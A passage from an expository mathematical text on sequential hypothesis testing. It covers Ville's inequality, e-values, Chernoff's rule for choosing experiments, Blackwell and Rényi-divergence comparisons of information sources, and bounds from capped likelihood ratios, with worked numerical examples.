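The Chernoff limit still holds, because it applies to observers who must decide after t periods even when the signals are nearly balanced. A sequential observer with a balanced record continues, and errs only if the total reaches the wrong boundary. Balanced records are exponentially rare after many periods, so continuing in those cases hardly raises the average number of observations.

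A deadline removes this advantage. If a sequential rule never takes more than n observations, an observer who always collects n can reach the same verdict by ignoring the surplus. The rule's overall chance of error is therefore at least that of the best fixed-sample test with n observations. An observer of weak signals who must always finish by observation 2,160 cannot reduce the chance of error below about 1%.

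*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) measures a related effect using film ratings. The ratio of the whole record's divergence to the exponent in the Hellinger lower bound on the errors is about 2 for a fixed number of weak observations, and would be 1 if the total evidence were the same in every run. For an algorithm that keeps choosing which option to sample, the ratio was 2.02 after 25 rounds but 1.09 after 3,000. The algorithm stops sampling an option when the evidence against it is strong enough, so the final total varies little from run to run.

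### How often evidence misleads

An observer who can stop at any time might stop exactly when the evidence favors a false hypothesis, but likelihood ratios limit how often this succeeds. If P is true, the probability that the ratio Q(record)/P(record) *ever* reaches k as signals arrive is at most 1/k.

To prove this, consider every record at which the ratio first reaches k. Each has P(record) ≤ Q(record)/k. No two of these records can occur in the same run, so their probabilities under Q add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under P therefore add up to at most 1/k.

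This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once. Markov's inequality gives the bound 1/k for the ratio at any single fixed time, and Ville's inequality gives the same bound even if the observer checks the ratio at every time.

With strong signals, the bound is exact whenever k is a power of 3. The odds reach 27 to 1 for the false hypothesis when misleading signals outnumber correct ones by three, which happens at some point in an endless run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. After exactly 20 signals, the odds are at least that misleading only 0.09% of the time. A dishonest observer can therefore mislead much more often by choosing when to stop, but still fails 26 times out of 27. If the same observer instead repeated an ordinary significance test at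 the 5% level after each observation, the test would almost surely reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Ville's inequality can be very cautious when observation ends early. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces it with an identity at a fixed horizon and derives lower thresholds. Suppose the observer will see at most 100 weak signals and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting P. Ville's inequality requires a ratio of 20, which 100 signals reach only about 0.06% of the time when P is true. A threshold of 5 is enough to keep the error within 5%. The observer may still stop earlier, but the guarantee can fail if monitoring continues past the 100th signal.

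### E-values and the best growth rate of evidence

Ville's inequality applies to more than likelihood ratios. An *e-value* is a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An *e-process* is a sequence of such quantities that keeps this property at every stopping time. The likelihood ratio Q/P is an e-value for testing P because its average under P is exactly 1, as Turing had noticed. An observer who rejects P when an e-process for P reaches 1/α wrongly rejects it with probability at most α, no matter how often they check.

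An e-process behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against P at odds that would be fair if P were true. The best bet over many rounds maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. Ram and Ramdas (2026) trace this principle to John Kelly and Leo Breiman in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*.

The maximum for i.i.d. signals is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Take any e-value E(x) for one signal, with an average of exactly 1 under P. Then M(x) = P(x) · E(x) is itself a probability distribution, so every such bet is a likelihood ratio M/P. If the signals really come from Q, the average of ln E is

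D(Q||P) − D(Q||M).

Evidence against P therefore grows fastest at rate D(Q||P), and the observer achieves this by betting on the true distribution, M = Q.

Replacing Q with the actual distribution of the data gives the growth rate for a gambler who bets on the wrong alternative. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves this rate as a long-run limit. Suppose P is a fair coin and the coin really lands heads 55% of the time. A gambler who bets on 55% gains 0.0050 nats per toss on average. One who bets on 60% loses 0.0001 per toss, and so builds up no evidence against P in the long run, even though the coin is biased in the direction they expected.

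Every sequential test with a guaranteed error α arises from some e-process that crosses 1/α, though that e-process may be a crude one that stays at zero and then jumps to 1/α. Ram and Ramdas showed how to build a steadily growing one out of good tests. Suppose test k has guaranteed error α(k), and we add a positive amount w(k) to a running total when it rejects. If the sum of w(k) · α(k) over all the tests is at most 1, the running total is an e-process, because test k ever rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α(k).

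The growth rate depends on the payments as well as the tests. An optimal test k with error 2^(−k) rejects after about k · ln 2/D observations, where D is the divergence of the true distribution from P. If every test pays one unit, the total grows only in proportion to time, so its exponential rate is zero. Payments proportional to 2^k/k² give the full rate D. Ram and Ramdas also proved that for this construction the tests must have the best possible average duration, and their durations must concentrate near that average.

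### How short a sequential test can be

Some observers only want to know when to reject P. They need no lower boundary, and if P is true they would rather continue forever. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, study tests that wrongly reject P with probability at most α and always reject it eventually if Q is true. The average duration of any such test under Q is at least

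ln(1/α)/D(Q||P).

The proof uses the data-processing argument again, with "rejects at some point" as the verdict. For the weak signal and α = 1%, the bound is 920 observations on average. An SPRT with only an upper boundary requires a surplus of 47 signals and takes 940 observations on average.

If P is a set of distributions, the smallest divergence from Q to any member replaces D(Q||P). Agrawal and colleagues proved the bound without requiring the distributions to have densities or a particular formula. They also proved a version for individual runs. As α shrinks through e^(−1), e^(−2) and so on, the duration divided by ln(1/α) is almost surely at least one over the divergence in the limit.

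A different cost appears when the observer does not know how far the truth lies from P. Suppose the question is whether a normal mean is positive, and the true mean is a small number Δ times the standard deviation. Even with α fixed, the average duration must be of order

(1/Δ²) · ln ln(1/Δ)

along sequences of ever smaller Δ. The observer has to be ready for effects of every size, and each size needs its own range of stopping times. A test that is quick for a given size has at least some small chance of wrongly rejecting within the corresponding range when the mean is zero. If the test were quick for too many sizes, these chances would add up to more than α. R. H. Farrell proved a result of this kind in 1964 for one-parameter families, and Agrawal and colleagues extended it to much more general sets.

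Their extension requires the alternatives to approach a common member of P. Without one, the extra factor can disappear. In their counterexample, each pair of distributions has its own possible outcomes, so the first observation reveals which pair is relevant.

Lower bounds of this type can be far below the number of observations that tests need. Balsubramani split this gap into terms on published data, including the items of a national science assessment. For Wald's test, the largest term usually arose because the bound was calculated with the permitted error rates, which were higher than the test's own. Using the test's own error rates brought the bound much closer to the measured number of observations. Overshoot is one cause of such gaps, as with the leak detector.

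### Choosing the next experiment

So far the observer has decided only when to stop. A doctor can also choose which test to order next, and a scientist can choose which experiment to run. Chernoff proposed a rule for making these choices in 1959 and explained the reasoning behind it in a later survey, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973).

Suppose each observation costs a small amount c. It pays to continue until the probability of being wrong is itself of order c. The average number of observations is then about ln(1/c)/D(P||Q) when P is true and ln(1/c)/D(Q||P) when Q is true. The cost of observing dominates the cost of mistakes, so the observer wants the experiment with the largest divergence under the true hypothesis. Since the observer does not know which hypothesis is true, Chernoff's rule uses the one the evidence currently favors:

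- if P is ahead, choose the experiment with the largest D(P||Q);
- if Q is ahead, choose the experiment with the largest D(Q||P).

Let P be the hypothesis that a patient is infected and Q the hypothesis that the patient is healthy. A doctor has two tests, and the results of repeated tests are independent.

| | Positive if infected | Positive if healthy | D(P‖Q) | D(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 50% | 5% | 0.830 | 0.495 |
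| Test B | 95% | 50% | 0.495 | 0.830 |

A positive result on test A adds 2.303 nats in favor of infection, and a negative one subtracts 0.642. On test B, a negative result subtracts 2.303 nats and a positive one adds 0.642. The doctor starts at even odds and uses test A first. If the result is positive, infection becomes ten times as likely as health, and the doctor repeats test A, which has the better chance of confirming infection. If the result is negative, health becomes 1.9 times as likely as infection, and the doctor switches to test B.

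For errors of one in a million, dividing ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 by the average divergence gives the approximate number of tests:

| | Patient infected | Patient healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test A only | 17 | 28 |
| Test B only | 28 | 17 |
| Alternating | 21 | 21 |
| Chernoff's rule | 17 | 17 |

These figures leave out overshoot and the early periods when the wrong hypothesis is ahead and the doctor uses the slower test. Those periods add less than one test on average in this example.

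When experiments have different costs, Chernoff advised comparing their information per unit of cost. If test A cost twice as much as test B, its 0.830 nats would become 0.415 per unit of cost, and the doctor would do better with test B even when infection is the leading hypothesis. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) focuses on unequal costs.

With more than two hypotheses, the observer has to separate the leading one from every alternative that would lead to a different decision, and the slowest of these comparisons limits the speed. The best choice may then be a random mixture of experiments. Suppose disease 1 is the leading hypothesis. One test separates it only from disease 2, at 0.5 nats per use, and another separates it only from disease 3, at 0.25 nats per use. With either test alone, the observer could never rule out one of the other two diseases.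 Using the first test a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time gives an average of 0.167 nats per use against both.

### What later work changed

Chernoff proved that the ratio of his rule's total cost to the lowest possible total cost approaches 1 as the cost per observation approaches zero. His proof assumed a finite number of hypotheses and experiments. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, allowed infinitely many hypotheses.

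Chernoff's rule was weak in the early stages because, as he conceded, it relies on a guess based on a few observations as much as on one based on many. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, tested it against a rule by George Box and William Hill, which approximates the expected reduction in uncertainty from each experiment. In their simulations, the observer had to find the one odd coin in a group or put three normal populations in order. With error probabilities of about 5%, the Box-Hill rule needed fewer observations. Chernoff's rule could begin with uninformative experiments, although small modifications improved it. However, the Box-Hill rule lacks the long-run guarantee of Chernoff's rule except in special symmetric problems.

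The original proof also assumed that every experiment helps distinguish every pair of hypotheses. The two tests for diseases 1, 2 and 3 violate this assumption, so an observer who wrongly favors one disease could choose a test that never corrects the mistake. *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) recounts how later authors dropped the assumption by having the observer occasionally pick an experiment uniformly at random. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) instead uses two phases. The observer first mixes experiments that together distinguish every pair, and follows Chernoff's rule only after one hypothesis has become sufficiently probable.

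*Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) gives a deterministic rule for finding an anomaly among several processes. The rule matches the long-run performance of Chernoff's randomized rule and does better with limited data.

Naghshvar and Javidi also let the number of hypotheses grow. Chernoff's theory holds that number fixed while the permitted error shrinks, so nearly all the observations go into confirming the leading hypothesis. With a million candidates, finding a plausible hypothesis may take most of the time. The speed of that search is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses divided by the average number of observations. Chernoff's rule and its early extensions have a provable speed of zero. Naghshvar and Javidi gave a second rule that achieves a positive speed under a technical condition. In a noisy search where the noise does not depend on how many places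 the observer checks at once, this rule achieves the best possible speed and the best possible error rate together.

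## Comparing two sources of evidence by their rates

A doctor who can alternate between two tests need not decide in advance which is better, but many observers have to settle on one source before any data arrive. Chernoff devised his 1952 index for a choice of this kind, between two tests. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the indices of the two tests, the *relative efficiency* of the first is

e = ln ρ₁ / ln ρ₂.

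In large samples, n observations with the first test give about the same error probabilities as e times n observations with the second. For likelihood-ratio tests, e is the first test's Chernoff information, C, divided by the second's. The strong signal has 115 times the Chernoff information of the weak one, which is close to the ratio of the 2,160 weak signals to the 19 strong ones needed for a 1% error.

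The index also measures how much information is lost when data are recorded crudely. Suppose normally distributed readings have means one standard deviation apart under P and Q, and an observer records only which side of the midpoint each reading falls on. This rounding lowers C from 0.125 to 0.079, so it takes about 158 rounded readings to tell P from Q as reliably as 100 full ones.

### A rare alarm against the strong signal

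Consider an alarm that sounds in a given period with probability 0.1 under P and 0.0001 under Q. It resembles the leak detector, but its false alarms are 100 times as common. Its divergences are

D(P||Q) = 0.1 · ln 1000 + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.9999) = 0.596,

D(Q||P) = 0.0001 · ln 0.001 + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999/0.9) = 0.105.

The overlap Z(s) is smallest at s = 0.72, where it equals 0.9414, so C = 0.060. Whether this source is better than the strong signal depends on the observer's aim:

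| Aim | Rate that matters | Strong signal | Rare alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few mistakes overall, with a fixed number of observations | C | 0.144 | 0.060 |
| Rarely choose P wrongly, with a fixed tolerance for missing P | D(P‖Q) | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| Rarely choose Q wrongly, with a fixed tolerance for missing Q | D(Q‖P) | 0.549 | 0.105 |

An observer who cares about both kinds of mistake should prefer the strong signal. With even prior odds, reducing the chance of a mistake to 1% takes 19 strong signals, compared with 40 periods of listening for the alarm.

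By Stein's lemma, the alarm is better in the long run for an observer who can tolerate missing P at some fixed rate. With limited data, the better source depends on that rate. If the observer has 100 periods and may miss P half the time, the chance of wrongly choosing P is 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ with the alarm and 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ with the strong signal. If the observer may miss P only 5% of the time, the chances are 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the strong signal is better by a factor of four million. The alarm's evidence comes from a few rings that are each strong evidence, and their number varies so much that this observer has to choose P after as few as five rings instead of the expected ten. By Strassen's formula, the alarm overtakes the strong signal at the 5% tolerance only after about 1,600 periods, when the chance of wrongly choosing P is below 10⁻³⁰⁰ with either source.

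The alarm has a more useful advantage in small samples. Suppose an observer has ten periods and must keep the chance of wrongly choosing P to 0.1%. If the observer chooses P whenever the alarm rings at least once, they meet this limit and detect P 65% of the time. With ten observations of the strong signal, they detect P at most 57% of the time, even if they randomize at the threshold. With twenty periods, the strong signal does better, detecting P 96% of the time against 74% for the alarm.

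An observer who can stop at any time learns faster from the strong signal than from the alarm, whichever hypothesis is true. When P is true, moving from even odds to a million to one in favor of P takes three rings of the alarm, or about 30 periods, compared with a surplus of 13 strong signals, or 26 periods. When Q is true, reaching the same odds in favor of Q takes about 132 periods with the alarm and still 26 with the strong signal.

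Statisticians have separate names for some of these aims. Kallenberg (1982) explains in *Chernoff Efficiency and Deficiency* that both error probabilities go to zero in Chernoff's comparison, while Bahadur's approach treats the two unequally.

### Better for every decision

Sometimes one source is at least as good as another whatever the aim. Anyone with the strong signal can garble it to produce the weak one, and can then do whatever the weak signal's owner could do. Source A *Blackwell dominates* source B if one can reproduce B by processing A's observations, possibly with added randomness, in the same way under both hypotheses. David Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when A gives at least as high an expected payoff as B in every decision problem, whatever the prior. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a simpler equivalent condition for two hypotheses,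 which is that for every test based on B, some test based on A is no more likely to make either kind of error.

Most pairs of sources fail this condition, because A has to be at least as good as B at every trade-off between the two errors. Processing mixes observations, so each likelihood ratio it produces is an average of the original ones. A can therefore dominate B only if A's largest likelihood ratio is at least as large as B's and A's smallest is at least as small as B's. The rare alarm's ratios are 1,000 and 0.9, and the strong signal's are 3 and ⅓, so neither source dominates the other.

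For example, suppose one observer starts at 100 to 1 against P and will act on P only if it becomes the more probable hypothesis. A single strong signal cannot change this observer's decision, but a ring of the alarm brings the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of P. A second observer starts at even odds and errs 25% of the time after one strong signal, but 45% of the time after one period with the alarm.

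### Sources that become comparable in large samples

Two sources that are not comparable after one observation can become comparable after many, which answers a question Blackwell (1951) raised in *Comparison of Experiments*. Suppose an expert knows the truth with probability ½ in each period and otherwise stays silent, while an amateur always answers and is right with probability 0.9. After one period, an observer who started at even odds errs 25% of the time with the expert and 10% with the amateur, but only the expert can make the observer certain, so neither source dominates the other.

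After t periods, the expert has stayed silent throughout with probability 2⁻ᵗ. The observer must then guess, and by biasing the guess can split a total error of 2⁻ᵗ between the two hypotheses in any proportion. The expert therefore dominates the amateur exactly when 2⁻ᵗ is no larger than the smallest sum of the two error probabilities that the amateur's answers allow:

| Periods | Expert | Amateur | Does the expert dominate? |
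|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | no |
| 6 | 1.56% | 1.71% | yes |
| 7 | 0.78% | 0.55% | no |
| 8 | 0.39% | 0.55% | yes |
| 9 | 0.195% | 0.178% | no |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.178% | yes |

With ten or more periods, the expert is better for every decision. This is the simplest case of an example in Azrieli's *Comment on “The Law of Large Demand for Information”* (2014), which left open how to recognize such pairs of sources from the distribution of a single observation.

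### Rényi divergence and the large-sample ranking

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found the answer in a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. The *Rényi divergence* of order λ is

R_λ(P||Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln Σ P(x)^λ · Q(x)^(1−λ)

for any positive λ other than 1. At λ = 1 it is defined by continuity and equals D(P||Q). As λ grows, rare observations with large likelihood ratios count for more, and in the limit only the largest log-likelihood ratio matters. For λ between 0 and 1 the sum is Z(λ), so C is the largest value of (1 − λ) · R_λ(P||Q) over that range. Orders below ½ add nothing new, because the orders above ½ with P and Q exchanged already determine them.

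| Order | Strong signal, both directions | Rare alarm, P over Q | Rare alarm, Q over P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.288 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.847 | 4.613 | 0.105 |
| infinite | 1.099 | 6.908 | 0.105 |

Source A *dominates B in large samples* if, for every sufficiently large n, n observations from A Blackwell dominate n from B. The theorem is that A does so if and only if its Rényi divergences are higher than B's at every order and in both directions. It has two conditions:

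- Both sources are *bounded*, meaning that their likelihood ratios stay between two positive numbers. (The theorem still holds if only B is bounded.)
- The largest log-likelihood ratios of A and B differ, and so do the smallest. Without this condition the theorem can fail, and Mu and colleagues give a counterexample.

The strong signal and the rare alarm therefore remain unranked however many observations the observer collects. Other pairs do become ranked. One example compares an instrument whose readings are uniform between 0 and 1 under Q and have density ½ + x under P with a binary signal that points to P half the time under Q and 63% of the time under P. If readings above ½ count as pointing to P, the instrument points to P only 62.5% of the time under P, so at even odds the binary signal is slightly better for a single guess. But the instrument has higher Rényi divergences and dominates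 in large samples. According to Mu and colleagues, almost any bounded source with at least three possible posteriors dominates some binary source in large samples but not after one observation.

The "only if" half of the theorem is easier. For each order and direction, there is a decision problem in which a higher Rényi divergence means a higher expected payoff. A source that is better for every decision must therefore have higher divergences. Rényi divergences add up over independent observations, so comparing n observations from each source gives the same ranking as comparing one.

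The "if" half requires comparing whole distributions of the running total. No source's raw total can be more likely than another's to exceed every threshold, because the average of exp(−ℓ) under P is 1 for every source. Mu and colleagues therefore subtract from ℓ an independent random number, exponentially distributed with mean 1. They prove that A Blackwell dominates B exactly when, under P, A's adjusted number is at least as likely as B's to exceed any threshold. The comparison then follows from large-deviation estimates of the kind Chernoff used at extreme thresholds, and from the law of large numbers at those in between.

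The proof also shows that 8b²/η³ observations are enough if no observation carries more than b nats, where η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the margin by which the relevant rates differ. For b = 1 and η = 0.1, this is 8,000 observations. Mu and colleagues describe the bound as far from tight.

Even when neither of two sources dominates the other, they can be compared in unequal amounts. The *dominance ratio* of A over B is the largest m/n for which n observations from A dominate m from B, and it equals the smallest ratio of their Rényi divergences over all orders and both directions. For the strong signal over the weak one, the ratio of divergences falls from 115 at order ½ to 10.98 at infinite order. In large samples, a strong signal is therefore worth at least about 11 weak ones for every purpose, and at most 115. The low figure applies to observers who act only on overwhelming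 evidence, because 100 strong signals supply at most 110 nats, while 1,200 weak ones can, very rarely, supply 120. One period of the rare alarm is worth between a tenth of a strong signal and just over six.

Two unranked sources can also become comparable when a third source is added to both. For pairs that meet the theorem's conditions, there is an independent source R such that A and R together dominate B and R together exactly when A has the higher Rényi divergences.

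Mu and colleagues could not extend their proof to more than two hypotheses, but they conjectured what the condition should be. In *Matrix majorization in large samples*, Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023) proved a slight variant of the conjecture for sources with finitely many outcomes, using algebra instead of large-deviation estimates. Their condition compares the sources by divergences that weight all the hypotheses at once. Strictly higher values are sufficient for one source to dominate another in large samples, and values at least as high are necessary. In *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments*, Haapasalo (2026) extended the result to continuous observations with bounded likelihood ratios and generalized the dominance ratio.

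### One decision at a time

An observer who faces one particular decision only needs the source that is better for that decision. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) fixes the prior, the payoffs and a finite list of actions, and shows that the source with the larger Chernoff information gives the higher expected payoff once there are enough observations. This ranks almost every pair of sources, including the strong signal above the rare alarm. But the number of observations needed depends on the decision, and it can be very large for an observer who starts at extreme odds against P.

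Moscarini and Smith also stated that two sources unranked by Blackwell's ordering remain unranked at every sample size, but the expert and the amateur are a counterexample. Azrieli showed that dominance in large samples lies strictly between Blackwell's ordering and Moscarini and Smith's. The two large-sample rankings differ because Moscarini and Smith's covers only decisions with finitely many actions. If decisions with infinitely many actions are included, the two rankings coincide for pairs that meet the conditions of the theorem of Mu and colleagues.

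### The demand for information

Moscarini and Smith then asked how many observations a buyer would order in advance at a price p each. After n observations, the expected payoff falls short of the payoff under certainty by about

c · exp(−Cn)/√n,

where c depends on the source, the prior and the payoffs. The next observation is worth about 1 − exp(−C) times this gap. (The formula assumes that the running total does not move on an evenly spaced grid, which excludes the strong signal.) Since the value of another observation falls exponentially, the buyer stops after roughly

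n = ln(1/p)/C

observations. A more precise version is

n = [ln(1/p) − ½ ln(ln(1/p)/C) + ln(c · (1 − exp(−C)))]/C,

which is correct to within one observation once the price is low enough.

Suppose a mistake costs one unit, the prior odds are even, and normally distributed readings have means one standard deviation apart:

| Price per reading | Readings bought | ln(1/p)/C | More precise formula |
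|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 24 | 55 | 20 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 75 | 111 | 73 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 128 | 166 | 126 |

The simple formula's estimates are far too high at all three prices, but it correctly predicts that equal percentage cuts in price add roughly equal numbers of readings. Cutting the price by a factor of 1,000 adds 51 readings the first time and 53 the second, compared with a long-run figure of 55. Sellers therefore cannot make up for low prices by selling more readings. When the price falls from a thousandth to a millionth, the buyer's spending falls from 0.024 to 0.000075.

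Buyers order fewer observations from a better source. A buyer who pays a millionth of the loss from a wrong decision for each reading orders 75 readings if the means are one standard deviation apart and 257 if they are half a standard deviation apart. Each reading from the noisier source reveals less, so more uncertainty remains for later readings to reduce.

These results apply when the buyer orders many observations. The first few can be worthless, as they were for the doctor with the antibody test, and a buyer in that position may want many or none. The exponential decline also depends on holding the prior and payoffs fixed. Moscarini and Smith cite a result by Enno Mammen that the most an extra observation can be worth, over all priors and all payoffs of limited size, shrinks only like 1/n.

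In *Consumer Theory for Cheap Information*, Baker (2022) lets a buyer divide a budget among several sources. With two hypotheses and cheap information, the best plan is to buy from one source. A mixture has less Chernoff information than the sum of its parts, because each source has its own best s and the mixture has to use a common one. One strong signal and one period of the rare alarm together have a C of 0.196, while their separate values add up to 0.204. The buyer should therefore choose the source with the most Chernoff information per unit of cost, which is the alarm if one period of it costs less than 42% as much as one strong signal.

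With more than two hypotheses, a mixture of sources can be best, as it was for the tests that separated three diseases. The buyer then aims to raise the Chernoff information of the pair of hypotheses that is hardest to tell apart as far as the budget allows. Baker proves that the buyer uses at most as many sources in more than negligible proportions as there are pairs of hypotheses, which means at most three sources for three hypotheses.

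## How a cap on likelihood ratios limits the speed of learning

A ring of the rare alarm adds 6.9 nats of evidence, while no strong signal adds more than 1.1. Many sources have a similarly low cap because errors can always occur before a result is reported. Suppose a laboratory accidentally swaps 1% of its samples for random ones, half of which test positive. A positive result then has a probability of at least 0.5% when the patient is healthy and at most 99.5% when the patient is ill, so its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 199, however accurate the test.

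A signal has a *cap* B if none of its observations has a log-likelihood ratio above B or below −B. The strong signal has a cap of ln 3 = 1.099, and the weak signal has a cap of 0.100.

### The simple limit

The running total moves by at most B per period, so after t periods it lies between −Bt and Bt. Every record is therefore at most exp(Bt) times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Adding up the records in any event A gives

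exp(−Bt) · Q(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ exp(Bt) · Q(A).

Let A be the event that the observer chooses P. If the observer errs with probability δ under either hypothesis, A has probability 1 − δ under P and δ under Q. Hence 1 − δ ≤ exp(Bt) · δ, which means

δ ≥ 1/(1 + exp(Bt)).

For one strong signal this bound is 25%, which equals the exact error. For five strong signals it is 0.4%, far below the true error of 10.4%, because the bound is calculated as if all five signals pointed the same way.

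The limit is more informative about single runs. An observer who starts at even odds cannot reach 99 to 1 before Bt is at least ln 99 = 4.595, which takes at least 46 periods with weak signals. Reaching those odds in exactly 46 periods requires every signal to be correct, which happens about once in 7 trillion attempts. On average, correct signals first outnumber incorrect ones by 46 after 920 periods.

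### The most informative source under a cap

The upper limit on the average speed is much lower than B. Let R = P(x)/Q(x) be the likelihood ratio of an observation. R lies between e^(−B) and e^B, and its average under Q is 1. The divergence D(P||Q) is the average under Q of R · ln R.

The graph of R · ln R bends upward, so between the two extreme ratios it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. The average of R · ln R is therefore at most the average height of the line, which is the line's height at R = 1 because R averages 1. A signal whose ratio takes only the two extreme values attains this bound, so no other source with the same cap has a higher divergence.

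This best source is a symmetric binary signal that matches the truth with probability p = e^B/(1 + e^B). Its surplus of right signals over wrong ones, 2p − 1, equals tanh(B/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Therefore

D(P||Q) ≤ B · tanh(B/2).

The Chernoff information follows in the same way. Z(s) is the average under Q of R^s, whose graph bends downward when s is between 0 and 1, so the straight line now lies below the curve. Every capped source has at least as much overlap as the binary signal at every s, which gives

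C(P,Q) ≤ ln cosh(B/2),

where cosh(x) = (e^x + e^(−x))/2. The strong and weak signals reach both limits for their caps.

| Cap B | Highest D | Highest C | Fewest periods to reach 99 to 1 in any run | Lowest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.00031 | 92 | 3,680 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 46 | 920 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.031 | 10 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.120 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 1.523 | 0.434 | 3 | 3.0 |

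When the cap B is small, the limits are close to B²/2 and B²/8, so halving the cap roughly quadruples the time an observer needs. When B is large, nearly every signal points to the true hypothesis, so halving the cap roughly halves the evidence from each signal and doubles the time.

The binary signal is also better for every decision. From a single binary signal, a machine can imitate any source with the same cap. If the signal points to P, the machine reports x with probability

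(p · P(x) − (1 − p) · Q(x))/(2p − 1),

and if the signal points to Q, it uses the same formula with P and Q exchanged. The cap ensures that these numbers are never negative, and they add up to 1. The reports then have distribution P when P is true and distribution Q when Q is true. The binary signal therefore Blackwell dominates every source with the same cap, after any number of periods. With even prior odds, no source capped at 1.099 nats can bring the chance of a mistake below 0.89% in 20 periods, or below 1% in fewer than 19. Choosing a different capped source in each period does not help either, since the machine can imitate whichever source the observer picks.

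If the most evidence one observation can give for P differs from the most it can give for Q, the log-likelihood ratio of the best source again takes only the two extreme values. The leak detector is such a source, so no detector with the same two limits lets an observer learn faster. No observation gives more than 0.105 nats of evidence against a leak, so neither D(Q||P) nor C can exceed 0.105 nats.

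*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) proves that a cap on the likelihood ratios of individual signals also limits how fast groups learn when their members watch each other act, in networks of any size.

### A guarantee from the cap and the average

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives a guarantee that depends only on the cap and the average step of the running total, so an observer can use it without knowing the whole distribution. Let D be the average step when P is true, and let S be the total after t periods.

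1. Take any u above 0. Whenever S is at or below zero, exp(−uS) is at least 1, so the probability that S ≤ 0 is at most the average of exp(−uS).
2. Because the steps are independent, this average is a product of t averages of exp(−uℓ), one for each period.
3. A step with average D that stays between −B and B has an average of exp(−uℓ) of at most exp(−uD + u²B²/2). The proof again compares a curve with a straight line.
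4. Setting u = D/B² makes the bound as small as possible.

The result is

probability that S ≤ 0 when P is true ≤ exp(−t · D²/(2B²)).

For the strong signal, D/B is 0.5, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a rate of 0.125, compared with the exact rate of 0.144. For the weak signal, the two rates agree to within about 0.1%. For a signal that matches the truth 99% of the time, Hoeffding's rate is 0.48 and the exact rate is 1.61. Hoeffding's rate can never exceed ½ because D cannot exceed B.

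The guarantee is also poor when most observations carry no evidence. Suppose a strong signal arrives in one period out of ten and the source is otherwise silent. The average step is a tenth as large, the cap is unchanged, and the guaranteed rate drops to 0.00125, the same as for the weak signal. The true rate is 0.0135, nearly 11 times as high. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for the most variable steps that the average and the cap allow, and this source's steps vary much less.

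### Hawthorne's convergence theorem

Philosophers of science have a related theorem. Bayesian confirmation theory uses probability to describe how evidence supports hypotheses, and its defenders want to show that evidence will probably expose false hypotheses. James Hawthorne published a theorem to this effect in 1993, with an explicit bound for finite amounts of evidence. The 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) states it for a true hypothesis P and a rival Q under these conditions:

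- The n observations are independent given each hypothesis, though they may come from different experiments.
- For some γ below 1/e², or about 0.135, every outcome x that is possible under P has Q(x)/P(x) ≥ γ.
- ε is a positive number below 1, and the average divergence per observation, D̄, is greater than ln(1/ε)/n.

Then, if P is true, the likelihood ratio of Q over P for the whole record falls below ε with a probability greater than

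1 − (1/n) · (ln γ)²/(D̄ − ln(1/ε)/n)².

The encyclopedia uses base-2 logarithms, but the units cancel. Only evidence for the true hypothesis, P, needs a cap here, because strong evidence for Q is rare when P is true, as in Ville's inequality.

A companion theorem covers experiments that can refute Q by producing an outcome that is impossible under Q. If each of m experiments has a probability of at least δ of producing such an outcome, the probability that at least one does so is at least 1 − (1 − δ)^m. For δ = 10% and m = 19, this lower bound is 86.5%.

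The main theorem is very conservative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time under P and one third under Q. The aim is a 95% chance that the tosses favor P by more than 16 to 1.

| Method | Tosses needed |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation to the true probability | 43 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 77 |
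| Hawthorne's formula with γ = ½ | 204 |
| Hawthorne's formula with γ just below 0.135 | about 1,520 |

The encyclopedia uses γ = ½, the coin's smallest likelihood ratio, although the theorem requires γ below 0.135. The formula still holds for this coin, but the theorem as stated gives only the last row.

The formula has the form of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of a sum, with (ln γ)² in place of the variance of one step. The gap between the guaranteed probability and 1 therefore shrinks like 1/n, whereas the true gap shrinks exponentially. After 204 tosses the theorem guarantees 95%, while the true probability is above 99.9999%. The theorem shows that learning happens and gives a sufficient number of observations, but it isn't useful for finding the exponential rate.

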